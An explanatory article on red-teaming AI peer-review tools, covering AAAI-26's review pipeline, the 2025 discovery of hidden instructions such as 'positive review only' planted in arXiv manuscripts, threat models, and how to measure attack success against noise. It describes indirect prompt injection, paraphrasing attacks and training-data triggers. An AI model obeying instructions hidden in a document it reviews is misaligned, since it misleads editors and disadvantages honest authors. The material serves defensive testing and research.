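# Red-teaming AI peer-review tools: how people and AI systems attack them to find weaknesses before deployment

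## What an AI review tool is and why authors attack it

Scientific journals and conferences use peer review to choose what to publish. Editors send a manuscript to other researchers in its field, called referees, and accept or reject it largely on the basis of their reports. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are now used in this process. An AI review tool uses one to read a manuscript and produce a review, a score or advice for a human referee. Authors benefit from a favourable assessment, and some have tried to get one by manipulating the tool instead of improving the paper. Red-teaming means attacking the tool on its operator's behalf, so that the operator can fix the weaknesses found.

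Venues turned to these tools because submissions outgrew the supply of referees. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), which runs one of the large annual AI conferences, received more than 30,000 initial submissions for its 2026 meeting, about twice as many as the year before. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that AAAI needed over 28,000 committee members to handle them. AAAI therefore ran a pilot between August and November 2025 in which each of the 22,977 papers that reached full review received one clearly labelled AI review. The system produced all the reviews in less than a day, at under $1 per paper.

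### One manuscript's path through the AAAI-26 system

An author can influence the tool only through the submitted file. According to AAAI's *Overview of the AI Review System*, the workflow has access only to the anonymous PDF, and the tool does not revise its review after the author's rebuttal. A PDF contains both machine-readable text and instructions for drawing the page, and the two can differ. The AAAI-26 system first resampled all images to a fixed resolution and converted the paper into markdown, a plain-text format with marks for tables and formulas. Its developers added the conversion because the model, OpenAI's GPT-5, misread equations and table structures when it had only the PDF. Later stages used both versions, and for the PDF the model received extracted text and pictures of the pages. Text that a human reader would not notice on the page can therefore still reach the model.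 The operator controls how the software converts the file, but not what the author puts in it.

Five stages then examined the paper, each with its own prompt (the written instructions an operator gives a model). The story stage looked at the problem, the gap the authors claim in earlier work, and whether the evidence supports the main claim. The presentation stage assessed clarity. The evaluations stage checked baselines, datasets and statistics, and the correctness stage checked equations, proofs and algorithms. Both could run Python code to check a calculation. The significance stage searched the web for related work and was instructed to count only published papers.

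An author has more influence over some of these stages than others. The first two rely mostly on framing and prose, which the author controls entirely. Rerunning a calculation in Python is a more independent check, although the author still chose which numbers to print. The literature search brings in material that other people wrote. It excludes preprints (manuscripts posted online before peer review), which has the side effect of making the search harder to manipulate, since anyone can post a preprint but few people can place a paper at a leading conference at will. Each stage also received the results of all earlier ones, so an impression that the author plants in the story stage can affect the last stage.

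The system next compiled a draft review. In response to one prompt, the model checked the draft against the paper and flagged unsupported claims and factual errors. In response to a final prompt, it revised the text. This self-critique is meant to correct the model's own mistakes. It offers less protection against attacks by the author, because the model checks the draft against the author's own manuscript.

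A second model, o4-mini, then checked the finished reviews for disclosed identities, offensive or biased content, and missing parts, and people inspected the reviews it flagged. This model never received the paper, so an author's text could not reach it directly, but it also could not detect a well-formed review that praised a weak paper.

Finally, the committee received the AI review, which had no score or recommendation, alongside at least two human reviews. Senior committee members used all the reviews to decide which papers advanced to a second phase. In a survey after the pilot, 13.8% of the responding committee members said the AI review had changed their evaluation or interpretation of the paper, and 55.6% said it had not. The respondents were volunteers, and the figures don't separate honest papers from manipulated ones, so they only roughly indicate what an attacker could gain. An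 author whose paper is near the acceptance threshold may need to change only one reader's mind. AAAI also planned to give senior members an AI summary of the reviews and discussion in the second phase, so an author's rebuttal could reach a model indirectly.

Biswas and colleagues describe the structure of AAAI's prompts but withhold their wording to make targeted attacks harder. Authors also could not run their papers through the system before submitting. AAAI says it had tested the system against known adversarial attacks.

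### Three settings that need different tests

The AAAI-26 review tool is an example of one run by the venue. One operator chose the model, wrote the prompts and sent every paper through the same steps. With that operator's cooperation, a red team can run a manuscript through the same system that will review real submissions, as often as its budget allows.

Another kind of AI review tool is an interface that human referees use. For its 2026 meeting, the machine-learning conference NeurIPS set up an experiment in which consenting referees can talk to a language model inside OpenReview, the website that handles submissions. The organisers randomly assign each paper to have its referees work unassisted, with an open-ended interface, or with one that gives more structured guidance. Area chairs, the senior members who oversee groups of papers, then assess the reviews without knowing which condition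 applied. The experiment includes only papers whose authors agreed, and the organisers log every exchange with the model.

When a referee puts questions to an AI tool, the output depends on those questions as much as on the manuscript. In *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, Lin (2026) tested hidden instructions, meaning text in a manuscript that addresses the AI reading the file and that a human reader does not notice. The instructions did not change the output when the user explicitly asked for criticism. The trial was informal, but it suggests that tests of a referee interface need to vary what the referee types. Testers could learn what referees really ask from the logs of a live experiment.

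The hardest setting to test is the private chatbot that a referee uses against the rules. ICML, another large machine-learning conference, divided its 2026 referees between a policy that banned language models and one that allowed them for limited purposes. It assigned the ban only to referees who had accepted it. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that 506 of these referees still used a model, in 795 reviews, about 1% of all reviews at the conference. Each submission must nominate a referee, and ICML rejected 497 papers whose nominee had broken the ban. The true number of violations was probably higher, because the organisers' method mainly caught people who pasted a model's output straight into the form. Semafor's *AI conference rejects papers over AI use* cites a 2025 AI conference at which 21% of the reviews were likely AI-generated.

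Venues differ on what counts as a violation. The permissive policy in ICML's *LLM Policy* lets a referee give a submission to a model that meets privacy requirements. NeurIPS forbids its referees to upload papers to chatbots. Lin cites a count of the top 100 medical journals, of which 46% prohibited AI in peer review, 32% permitted limited use and 22% gave no guidance. Red teams face the same practical difficulty everywhere, because the referee picks the model and improvises the prompt. A venue can only test popular chatbots with plausible requests and hope that they resemble actual use.

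Authors have little or no opportunity or reason to attack some tools used around peer review. REVAS, described in ACL Rolling Review's *Using the REVAS review assistant tool in the ARR-May cycle* (2026), comments on a referee's draft review and never receives the manuscript. Other tools, such as the Google system described in *NeurIPS Supports Authors with Google's Paper Assistant Tool (PAT)*, by Deisenroth, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, give authors private feedback before submission and play no part in the decision.

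### Why a model can mistake a manuscript for its instructions

A language model takes a single sequence of text, computes which fragment is likely to come next, adds it, and repeats. When an operator requests a review, software joins the operator's prompt and the manuscript into one sequence, and the model's answer continues from the whole of it. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), explains that, as a result, current models enforce no security boundary between instructions and data inside a prompt.

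Older software has such a boundary. A programmer can send a database a command and a customer's name separately, and the database will not execute the name, whatever it contains. A language model receives its instructions and the manuscript as one sequence of text, with nothing reliable to show where the instructions end. If a passage in the manuscript reads like an instruction, the model may follow it. An operator can label the manuscript as material for assessment, but the label is more text in the same sequence.

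Security researchers call the resulting attack prompt injection. It is indirect when the instruction comes from a document or web page that the system processes rather than from the user. A hidden instruction in a manuscript is therefore an indirect prompt injection. An NCSC official quoted in TechRadar's *Prompt injection attacks might 'never be properly mitigated' UK NCSC warns* sees a good chance that developers will never prevent prompt injection as thoroughly as they have prevented SQL injection, an older attack on databases.

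Models do not always follow hidden instructions. When ICML's organisers hid a harmless instruction in test files shortly before the 2026 deadline, most models followed it more than 80% of the time, and some ignored it. The test does not show how often a self-serving instruction works, because a request for praise conflicts with the referee's task in a way that a request to insert a phrase does not.

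### The motive, and the discovery of July 2025

ICML received over 33,000 submissions in 2026 and accepts roughly 20 to 25%, according to the blog essay *Information Transit Got the Wrong Man*. The essay describes an accepted paper chiefly as a line on a CV, and careers depend on such lines. Gal (2026), in *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community*, concludes that once AI reviews influence editorial decisions, authors have an incentive to write for the AI. Some respondents to the AAAI survey raised the same worry.

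Authors have an incentive to attack even where AI reviewing is forbidden. An author who hides an instruction in a paper does not know whether any referee will use a chatbot, but adding the instruction takes almost no effort. Suppose that 21% of reviews are AI-generated, as at the conference Semafor cites, and that a paper gets three independent reviews. The chance that at least one is AI-generated is then 1 − 0.79³, or about 51%. Real reviews are not independent, and the rate varies between venues, but with odds like these an author might think the attempt worthwhile if the risk of detection seemed low.

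People were hiding text to influence AI systems before researchers tried it in academic papers. Job applicants had hidden text in résumés to influence automated screening, and in early 2023 researchers planted text on their own web pages that led Microsoft's Bing chatbot to repeat false statements about them. *Cientistas ocultam comandos de IA em artigos para obter boas avaliações*, an article in the Brazilian magazine Superinteressante, traces the academic version to a November 2024 social-media post in which an Nvidia researcher suggested hidden instructions to protect against harsh AI reviews.

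The practice became public in July 2025, when Nikkei Asia's *'Positive review only'* (2025) reported concealed instructions to AI reviewers in 17 papers on arXiv, a site where researchers post preprints. The lead authors came from 14 institutions in eight countries, including Waseda University in Japan, KAIST in South Korea and Columbia University in the United States. Most of the papers were in computer science.

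Lin repeated the search within days and found 18 such papers. Ten contained only a request for a favourable review, three a request to recommend acceptance, two both requests, and three an outline for the whole review, including which trivial weaknesses to mention. Much of the wording was nearly identical across papers, which suggests that authors copied it from one another. Lin found no cases on four other preprint sites or in published journals. Eighteen is a lower bound because an author can include the instruction in the copy that goes to referees and delete it before posting the paper, and outsiders cannot search a conference's submission system.

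The authors who spoke to Nikkei Asia disagreed about whether the practice was acceptable. An associate professor at KAIST called the instruction inappropriate and said the paper would be withdrawn from a conference. A professor at Waseda defended the practice as a check on lazy referees who break the ban on AI. Lin rejects that defence, and the wording of the instructions supports him. A trap for referees only has to expose the use of AI, so it doesn't need to benefit the author. An honest trap is easy to build, as ICML showed with one that requested two arbitrary phrases.

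A later case fits Lin's warning about deleted instructions. Retraction Watch's *'Give this paper a good review'* (2026) reports that Nick Brown, a visiting scholar at Linnaeus University in Sweden, found an instruction inside a figure in a preprint. The instruction was not in the version published in *Computer Methods in Biomechanics and Biomedical Engineering*, which the publisher has since retracted. The preprint was not about computer science, and it was on SSRN, one of the sites where Lin had found no hidden instructions in 2025.

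### Red-teaming, benchmarks and misconduct detection

NIST, the US standards agency, defines *artificial intelligence red-teaming* in its glossary as structured testing that looks for an AI system's weaknesses, often under controlled conditions and in collaboration with its developers. The *Glossary of Terms* of the NTIA, a US telecommunications agency, adds that dedicated teams usually do this work, using adversarial methods. For a review tool, this means that testers act as dishonest authors would, but in the operator's interest. *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean*, from the Georgetown research centre CSET, objects to calling every test of an AI system red-teaming.

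An accuracy benchmark measures how well a tool does its ordinary job. The AAAI-26 team built one, SPECS, by having a model plant 783 errors in copies of 120 accepted papers and counting how many the reviews identified. The full system found 64% of them, against 43% for a single prompt. Nobody chose those errors to get past the tool, and the result is an average over a fixed set. A red team looks for manuscripts that make the tool fail. One reliable way to make it fail is a serious finding even if the average stays high, because authors can copy it. A tool could therefore score higher on SPECS and be just as easy to manipulate.

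Misconduct detection looks for people who have broken a rule. For each submission, ICML's organisers drew two phrases at random from a list of 170,000 and hid an instruction in the PDF telling any language model to use both in its review. They then searched the incoming reviews for the pair, and people checked every match by hand. This is indirect prompt injection, the same technique that the dishonest authors used, but the organisers used it to catch and penalise referees. Red-team testers attack a tool with permission and give its operator a list of faults to repair, rather than looking for someone to penalise.

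The two activities can interfere with each other. NeurIPS also hid instructions in its 2026 papers to catch referees who used AI. The Scientist's *A Trap for AI Use in Peer Reviews Sparks Controversy* (2026) describes how one referee, the computer scientist Sören Auer, found such an instruction and at first rejected the paper because he thought its authors had written it. A red team that tests with files from such a conference has to remove the venue's own instructions before it can attribute any change in a review to its attack.

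## Defining the attacker and measuring whether an attack worked

Before a test, testers need to write down who is attacking the tool, what the attacker wants and what would count as success. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, treat an attack success rate as an estimate of an underlying probability. That probability is well defined only once testers have fixed a threat model with three parts: a criterion for success, the range of cases the attacker cares about, and the conditions under which the attacker works. They developed this scheme for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a chatbot to comply with harmful requests, but it also applies to review tools. There, the cases are manuscripts, and the conditions are what the attacker can see, what they can change and what resources they have.

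### Who attacks, and for what

The usual attacker is an author who wants a higher score or an acceptance. Some authors have a narrower aim, such as keeping one damaging criticism out of the review. That aim matters most for tools like AAAI's, whose reviews carried no score. In *Publish to Perish*, Collu, Salviati and colleagues (2025) describe two other reasons for an author to hide an instruction, neither of which is to gain acceptance. One is to stop the model from producing a usable review. The other is to mark the review so that the author can later prove a referee used AI. An operator should still test whether hidden instructions can prevent a usable review, because a tool that cannot review a paper has failed whatever the author's motive was.

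A rival wants to lower a competitor's score but normally cannot edit the competitor's file, so the rival has to work through something else the tool reads, such as the papers its literature search finds. A colluding referee has the manuscript and types the prompts, so they can simply ask the tool for strengths. To test for this, the red team varies the referee's request and keeps the manuscript fixed, which is the reverse of a test of author attacks.

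### Access, budget and limits

An attacker with black-box access can submit papers and read the reviews but cannot see the model or its prompts. Real authors often have less access than that. For example, authors who submitted to AAAI could not try the tool beforehand. Such authors can still develop an attack by testing it on a stand-in reviewer, a model they run privately in place of the real one. An attacker with full knowledge has the operator's model and exact prompts.

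Collu and colleagues assume an author who knows neither the model nor the referee's prompt. To get realistic prompts, they asked researchers at four European universities what they would type. Four people answered, with prompts of 130 to more than 1,000 words. Kaneko (2026), in *Paraphrasing Adversarial Attack on LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, measured how much knowledge of the model helps. Averaged over five conferences' scales, the original papers scored 2.7. Rewordings developed against the same model that later reviewed them scored 4.2 to 4.5, and those developed against a different model scored 3.2 to 3.8. Keeping the model secret therefore reduced the gain, but much of the gain remained. A red team has reason to test attacks developed with the reviewing model, to measure the worst case, and attacks developed without it, to measure what an ordinary author could manage.

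Attackers' budgets also vary widely. In *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) spent about five minutes and $1 per paper, trying 20 candidate rewordings in most settings. Kaneko's search tried eight candidates at each of 32 steps and collected eight reviews per candidate, or roughly 2,000 reviews per paper. A success rate means little without the budget, because an attacker who makes more attempts is more likely to find one that works.

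The last part of the threat model is what the attacker must leave alone. Usually a human referee must not notice the manipulation, and the science must stay the same. Li and colleagues state this formally. Let V(x) be the score that careful experts would give manuscript x, and f(x) the score from the AI tool. The attacker looks for an altered manuscript x′ that makes f(x′) as high as possible, subject to

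|V(x′) − V(x)| ≤ ε

where ε allows for the ordinary noise in human judgement. A second condition requires the new text to look about as predictable to a language model as normal scientific prose does.

Nobody can compute V, so experimenters rely on substitutes. Li and colleagues changed only the abstract, about 3.5% of a conference paper's text. Kaneko discarded rewordings that an automated measure scored as too different from the original, and had three doctoral students check a sample of 64 for meaning and naturalness. These substitutes can fail. One of Li and colleagues' three strategies exaggerates the paper's claims, and an expert who noticed would mark the paper down. Hatzel, Steindl and Strich (2026), in *Review Arcade*, told a model to make only cosmetic edits, but it often reorganised the text, which may have improved some papers. A higher score for a clearer paper is not obviously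 a fault in the tool. In another version of the experiment, they let the model fabricate results. This is fraud and needs a separate test because it changes the science.

### A check for missing attacks

*When AI reviews science* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists twelve attacks by the stage of review at which they occur. The list is a useful checklist because a red team that starts from the submitted PDF can easily forget other routes of attack.

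| Stage | Attacks | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Training and data retrieval | Contaminating the data; planting a trigger that the model learns to reward | A way to get documents into the data |
| Desk review (first screening) | Overstated abstract and conclusion; imitating the structure of a strong paper | Text editing |
| Deep review | Padding with mathematics and jargon; stacking keywords and praise; conclusions the evidence does not support; hidden instructions | Mostly text editing |
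| Rebuttal | Confident contradiction of the review without new evidence | A tool that reads the rebuttal |
| Whole system | Exploiting prestige or leaked identities; inferring the scoring rules; collusion through fake accounts | Author lists, past reviews or many accounts |

An operator can cross out attacks that its system makes impossible, provided it records why. For example, AAAI could cross out the rebuttal attack for its review model, but not for its planned AI summary of the discussion. The collusion entry includes an attack that harms rivals without altering their files, in which someone floods a topic with weak papers so that a system that balances topics rejects genuine submissions in the same area.

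Wang and colleagues also rate each attack for difficulty and concealment, and mark seven of the twelve as evidenced in practice. For four of the seven, the evidence is the paper's own controlled probes, so the mark means that someone has demonstrated the attack, and readers can infer little from it about how often authors use the attack. The table has no entry for a genuine referee who steers the tool through the prompt, so a red team testing a referee interface would have to add one.

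### Score shift, success rate and the noise floor

The basic experiment uses pairs. Testers take a manuscript, make an attacked copy, and have the tool review both copies with the same model version, prompt and settings. For n papers, let cᵢ be the mean score of the clean copy of paper i and aᵢ the mean score of its attacked copy. Then

score shift = (1/n) × Σ (aᵢ − cᵢ)

attack success rate = attacked copies that reach the goal ÷ attacked copies tested

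The score shift should be averaged over every paper, including those on which the attack failed. Li and colleagues' headline gains of 1.31 and 0.88 points on a 10-point scale are averages over successful attacks only. With a success rate of about 38%, a gain of 1.31 points would average about 0.5 points across all papers if the other papers' scores did not change.

Neither formula allows for the fact that a language model can give different answers to the same request. The noise floor is how often the outcome changes when the tool simply reviews the clean copy again. Hatzel and colleagues measured it on 984 papers. With no edits at all, 27% of papers scored higher the second time, 28% scored lower and 45% stayed the same. After ten rounds of cosmetic editing, 36% scored higher. Most of that 36% is therefore what rerunning the tool would have produced anyway. The quantity that an operator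 wants is

net success = success rate of attacked copies − rate at which clean copies reach the same outcome on re-review

which here is about 9 percentage points.

The noise floor has to count changes in the attacker's direction only. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Final Decisions*, define a decision change rate, the share of papers whose decision differs after an intervention. Their interventions altered the intermediate notes from which a model reached its decision, but the measure works equally well for altered manuscripts. It counts changes both ways, so an attack that turned 20 rejections into acceptances and 20 acceptances into rejections would look powerful and gain authors nothing overall. They pair it with the mean shift in acceptance probability,

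ΔP = (1/n) × Σ (pᵢ′ − pᵢ)

where pᵢ and pᵢ′ are the probabilities of acceptance before and after. ΔP keeps the direction, and it also registers movement that stops short of the threshold. Testers can use it only if the tool produces a probability or they can estimate one from repeated reviews.

A noise floor measured on one tool does not carry over to another. When Hatzel and colleagues ran four open-weight models three times on each paper, at least one score differed from the others for 40.5% of papers. *APRES* (2026), by contrast, reports very stable accept and reject decisions when the same model ran twice with a refined rubric and a ranking method. Settings may explain some of the difference. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of AI essay graders, traced between 38% and 100% of the variation between reruns to the sampling temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses each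 word. Testers should therefore measure noise at the settings the operator will use.

Repeating each review helps separate the attack's effect from random variation, since averaging k independent reviews divides the random error by √k. Li and colleagues collected eight reviews of each copy and counted success in two ways. Under the looser rule, the mean score only had to rise, and the best of the three rewording strategies succeeded for over 60% of papers. Under the stricter rule, the rise also had to be statistically significant at the 5% level, and about 38% succeeded. The looser figure is weak evidence because an attack with no effect would raise the mean for almost half of all papers by luck, and trying three such attacks could bring the share to three quarters, less any ties. Under the stricter rule, luck accounts for at most about 15% (three tries at 5% each), so the 38% reflects a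 real effect.

Averaging repeated scores cannot correct a tool that is consistently wrong. In *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026), GPT-4o-mini rated 230 papers five times each from their abstracts. With a fixed acceptance cutoff of 6, agreement with the true decisions stayed around 0.05 (where 0 is chance), however many runs were averaged. Averaging more runs reduced the noise, but the scores remained too high to pick out the rejected papers.

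A real submission may also get only one AI review. An operator who runs one review per submission needs the success rate for single reviews as well, because an attack that reliably raises an eight-review average by a small amount may seldom change the verdict of a single review.

### The trouble with testing only rejected papers

Testers often choose rejected papers, whose authors have the strongest motive to cheat. The matching measure is

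success given an initial reject = papers rejected when clean and accepted when attacked ÷ papers rejected when clean

An author with a weak paper would care about exactly this number. It overstates the effect of the attack, however, when the tool under test also did the rejecting. Some papers get a low first score because they are weak, and others because they drew an unusually harsh review. The second group will tend to do better next time with no help from anyone. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. If the tool's scores average m, and r is the correlation between two reviews of the same paper, then under a simple linear model

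expected second score = m + r × (first score − m)

Suppose m is 5.5 and r is 0.7. A paper that scored 3.5 the first time should average 5.5 − 0.7 × 2 = 4.1 the second time. A tester who attacked this paper between the two reviews would credit the attack with 0.6 points that came from chance.

How a rejected paper's score changes when an AI tool reviews it again depends on whether humans or the tool rejected it. About a third of the papers in Hatzel and colleagues' sample had failed the conference's human review. When the AI tool reviewed those papers again unedited, 26% scored higher and 29% lower, so there was no upward drift. Human referees had rejected them, and chance errors in human scores have little to do with chance errors in the AI's. Cosmetic edits raised the scores of 42% of these papers, a net effect of about 17 points, which was nearly twice the effect in the whole sample. Rejected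 papers can thus be easier to inflate even without regression to the mean, perhaps because their scores have more room to rise.

Kaneko's sample is riskier because it includes only papers that the AI reviewers had scored below half the maximum, and some of those scores may have been unlucky. As a control, the study included an equal number of plain rewordings made without feedback from the reviewer. On the ICLR conference's 0–10 scale, the originals averaged 4.2, the plain rewordings 4.6 and the optimised ones between 5.2 and 6.4, depending on the model that wrote them. Any rebound from an unlucky first score would raise the scores of both kinds of rewording, so the gap between them is the safer estimate of the optimisation's effect.

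Regression to the mean makes some published results hard to interpret. Li and colleagues find a success rate above 50% for papers that the AI at first rejected and below 30% for borderline ones, and conclude that AI reviewers are especially unstable on papers they dislike. If the same clean reviews were used both to sort the papers and as the baseline, regression to the mean explains part of the difference, though averaging eight reviews would keep that part small. In *LLM-REVal* (2025), revision significantly raised one AI reviewer's scores for papers it had marked low, but not the scores from a Gemini model that had not marked them low. The paper attributes this to different grading habits, but selecting papers for their low scores could produce a similar pattern.

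To fix this, testers can have the tool review the clean copies again after choosing the papers, and use those fresh reviews as the baseline, which takes little extra work. They should also include papers from the whole range of quality. Zhu, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *When Your Reviewer is an LLM*, drew 1,441 papers from two conferences, ranging from rejected submissions to the top 5%, and compared reviews of the clean and attacked versions of each paper. A sample like this over-represents rare groups such as the top 5%, so testers have to weight the results by each group's real share of submissions before reporting an overall rate.

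### A worked example with 200 papers

In a hypothetical test, a tool rejects 200 papers on first review. Testers then have it review a clean copy and an attacked copy of each paper. It accepts 24 of the clean copies (12%) and 76 of the attacked copies (38%). Comparing the attacked copies with the first review alone would attribute all 76 acceptances to the attack. Subtracting the 12% accepted without an attack gives a net success rate of 26 percentage points.

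The uncertainty depends on how the testers treat the two groups. If they regard them as independent samples, the standard error is

√(0.12 × 0.88 / 200 + 0.38 × 0.62 / 200) ≈ 0.041

and the 95% interval is 26 ± 8 points, or about 18 to 34. With 50 papers and the same rates, it would be 26 ± 16.

The groups are not independent, though, because they contain the same papers. A borderline paper is likely to flip in both conditions and a hopeless one in neither. A paired analysis uses this information, for which the testers need to know which papers flipped as well as how many. Suppose that 18 papers flipped both times, 58 only when attacked, 6 only when clean and 118 not at all. The 18 and the 118 cannot tell the two conditions apart, so the evidence lies in the 58 against the 6. The standard error becomes

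√(58 + 6 − (58 − 6)² / 200) / 200 ≈ 0.036

and the interval narrows to about 19 to 33. The more the two sets of flips overlap, the greater the improvement. McNemar's test, the standard significance test for paired yes-or-no outcomes, makes the same comparison of 58 with 6.

Reviewing the same papers more times does not make up for testing too few papers. Collu and colleagues collected 1,040 clean reviews from GPT-4o by having it review 26 papers ten times under each of four prompts. These reviews show how the model behaves on those 26 papers much more precisely than how it would behave on a new submission. A valid uncertainty interval has to account for both the choice of papers and the variation between runs.

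### Three success rates for one attack

Suppose the attack in the example was a hidden instruction that asked for a particular phrase as well as a favourable verdict. The testers could count three things. The first two rows here are again invented.

| What the testers count | Attacked copies | Clean copies, reviewed again | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review contains the requested phrase | 170 (85%) | 0 (0%) | 85 points |
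| Score is above the first clean score | 130 (65%) | 70 (35%) | 30 points |
| Reject becomes accept | 76 (38%) | 24 (12%) | 26 points |

All three are legitimate attack success rates. The first shows that the tool follows instructions in manuscripts, which an engineer would want to fix even if no decision had changed. An editor would care more about the last. Each has a different baseline rate without an attack. A clean review will hardly ever contain an arbitrary phrase by accident, and Collu and colleagues found none of their markers in any clean review, but scores often rise by chance.

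Their results also show that an attack can raise a paper's score without changing the decision. A conference had rejected all 26 papers, yet GPT-4o gave the clean copies an average of 7.9 out of 10. The stronger of two hidden instructions raised this to 9.8. If a tool recommended acceptance at 6 or above, this attack would change almost no decisions, because nearly all the papers would have passed without it. Testers therefore can't tell from a favourable review of an attacked paper whether the attack worked unless they also have a review of the clean copy.

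A review's written criticism can change independently of its score. Zhu and colleagues measured ratings, strengths and weaknesses separately. General hidden instructions raised the ratings modestly and left the strengths and weaknesses largely unchanged, while instructions aimed at particular fields of the review form changed both ratings and weaknesses. For an attack meant to suppress criticism, testers can calculate the share of flaws named in a first clean review that are missing from the attacked review, then subtract the share missing from a second clean review.

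Using another model to count the criticisms in a review may be unreliable, because wording alone can affect automated scores. *Judging a Review by its Cover* (2026) reworded reviews while keeping their content, and many automated measures of review quality still gave systematically different scores, some higher and some lower. An attack that changed only a review's tone could therefore be mistaken for one that suppressed criticism. A more robust method is to plant a known error in the manuscript, as AAAI's developers did for their benchmark, and have a person check whether each review mentions it.

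Testers could instead measure the attack's effect on the committee's final decision, which is what authors ultimately want to change. But human decisions are also noisy. Zhu and colleagues cite an experiment at NeurIPS in which a second committee would have rejected about 57% of the papers that the first accepted. Because of this noise, testers would need far more papers to detect the influence of one AI review than to test the tool alone.

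These choices also affect whether two published rates can be compared. Chouldechova and colleagues require that both estimate the same kind of quantity and measure it validly. Li and colleagues report a rate of 38% for superficial rewording and Hatzel and colleagues report 36%, but the two rates measure different quantities. The 38% is the share of rejected papers whose scores rose by a statistically significant amount over eight reviews, using the best of three strategies. The 36% is the share of all papers, accepted and rejected, whose scores rose by any amount, and 27 of those 36 percentage points also appeared without an attack.

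## How human testers examine a review tool

Once a red team has settled its threat model and measures, people have to pick papers, attack the tool and work out what went wrong. AAAI and several research groups have described parts of this work. The descriptions here of who is on the team and how they rate severity draw on general red-teaming practice, and AAAI's public account of its own tests covers neither.

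### From choosing papers to reporting a failure

Testers can start with past papers whose outcomes they know, which lets them see whether an attack gets better reviews for papers that human referees rejected. Wang and colleagues drew 100 papers from the 2025 ICLR conference, 25 from each of four decisions (oral presentation, spotlight, poster and rejection). AAAI tested versions of its workflow on public papers and reviews from recent conferences. However, past papers may be in the model's training data, so its review may be influenced by a paper's known outcome or by differences between an altered passage and the original. *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of errors planted in papers, reduced this risk by using only papers first posted after January 2025, which was later than the stated training cutoff of four of the five models tested.

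The team needs people who understand how software reads a file and how attackers hide text in it. It also needs scientists from the paper's field, who can judge whether an altered manuscript still makes the same claims and whether a criticism missing from the review was a good one. One scientist per paper may not be enough. Xi and colleagues had two machine-learning researchers independently judge whether a model had found a known error, and the two disagreed in 32 of 285 cases.

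Next, the testers write probes that each target one step of the tool, so that a failure shows which part needs repair. AAAI describes "test case" papers written for specific steps, including finding mathematical or logical errors. Wang and colleagues tested the rebuttal stage by answering the AI referee's criticisms with a confident reply that contained no evidence. For a pipeline like AAAI's, testers could also check whether invisible text survives the file conversion. They could remove a submission's citation of a published paper that undermines its claim of novelty, then check whether the literature search still finds that paper.

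Testers then need a record of every run. Biswas and colleagues saved logs, checkpoints and reports from all stages of the AAAI-26 system for auditing. A red team should also keep the exact file, prompts and settings. It should record the date too, because a model's name may not identify its version. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, tested AI models and two commercial review tools on psychology papers with planted errors. Several of the model names were aliases that the provider updates in place, and the commercial tools showed no version, so the run dates are the only indication of which versions Litvak tested.

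A failure that happens once may be chance, so testers should repeat each attack, just as AAAI ran its system several times on the same inputs to check that the reviews were consistent. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) analysed a public competition to attack AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with software tools. When they reran successful attacks against the same model, the attacks did not always work again. Testers should report a failure as a count, such as 7 of 10 runs, next to the count for the clean copy.

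The operator also needs to know which failures to repair first. A sensible severity rating would take into account how often an attack changes a decision, how much skill and money it takes, and whether a human referee would notice it. An edit that takes little skill or money, goes unnoticed, and turns many rejections into acceptances should rank at the top. An attack that only makes the tool insert an odd phrase should rank lower but still belongs in the report.

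The report should contain both copies of the manuscript, the logs and the counts, so that the operator can reproduce the failure and later check the fix. If the weakness lies in the underlying model, its developer needs the report too. Dziemian and colleagues offer a precedent for what to publish. They gave each participating AI company the attacks on its own models and on open-weight ones, and gave the full set to government institutes in Britain and the United States. They published 95 attacks on one open-weight model, none of which worked on any closed model.

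### What AAAI disclosed about its own tests

AAAI told authors before the 2026 conference that its system used both AI and conventional software to detect and flag attacks in manuscripts. It also said it had tested the system against "known adversarial attacks".

During the live run, the developers put a first batch of 30% of the papers, about 6,900, through the core review stages and inspected the outputs by hand before processing the rest. A pause like this can catch unreadable files and garbled reviews before they affect every author, but it is much less likely to expose a successful attack. A hidden instruction that works produces a fluent, favourable review, and the inspectors had no clean copy of the submission for comparison. AAAI had also promised not to update the review algorithm mid-cycle, which kept the treatment of papers equal but left little room to fix a weakness discovered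 late.

Neither AAAI's overview nor the paper by Biswas and colleagues gives results from the adversarial tests, though the paper reports other checks in detail. For example, the developers looked for invented references in a sample of 100 reviews containing 1,356 citations and found one faulty citation, which named the wrong venue for a real paper.

Outsiders therefore don't know which attacks AAAI tried, on how many papers, or how often the attacks succeeded after subtracting the noise floor. They also can't tell how many honest papers the safeguards flagged by mistake, or whether a hidden instruction in any of the 22,977 real papers got through. Even a thorough test against known attacks doesn't show how the system would respond to a new one.

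AAAI reasonably withheld its prompts as a precaution, but that does not explain the missing results. A success rate for each class of attack might show an author which class to try, but it would not help much with wording the attack. Withholding the prompts also means that only AAAI can test the system it used. An outside team could attack the same model with its own prompts, but it would be testing only an approximation of AAAI's system.

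Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, argue that today's AI systems should not produce reviews and that any automation must be resistant to gaming. They also complain that conferences rarely disclose where they use language models to screen papers, which leaves the community unable to decide what to automate. By their standard, the operator of a review tool would have to support its assurances with figures.

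### Planted errors

AAAI published figures for SPECS, its benchmark of planted errors. The name comes from the five criteria that the system's stages assess: story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance.

AAAI's developers used papers from its 2025 proceedings whose source files were public. A model edited the source to introduce an error of a given type, such as a missing baseline or a misinterpretation of the data. The developers kept an edit only if it matched a real passage in the file and the paper still compiled, which left 783 altered papers. The full system and a single-prompt baseline each reviewed all of them. Another model then judged the reviews. It counted an error as caught only if the review named it explicitly and a passage from the review supported that judgement.

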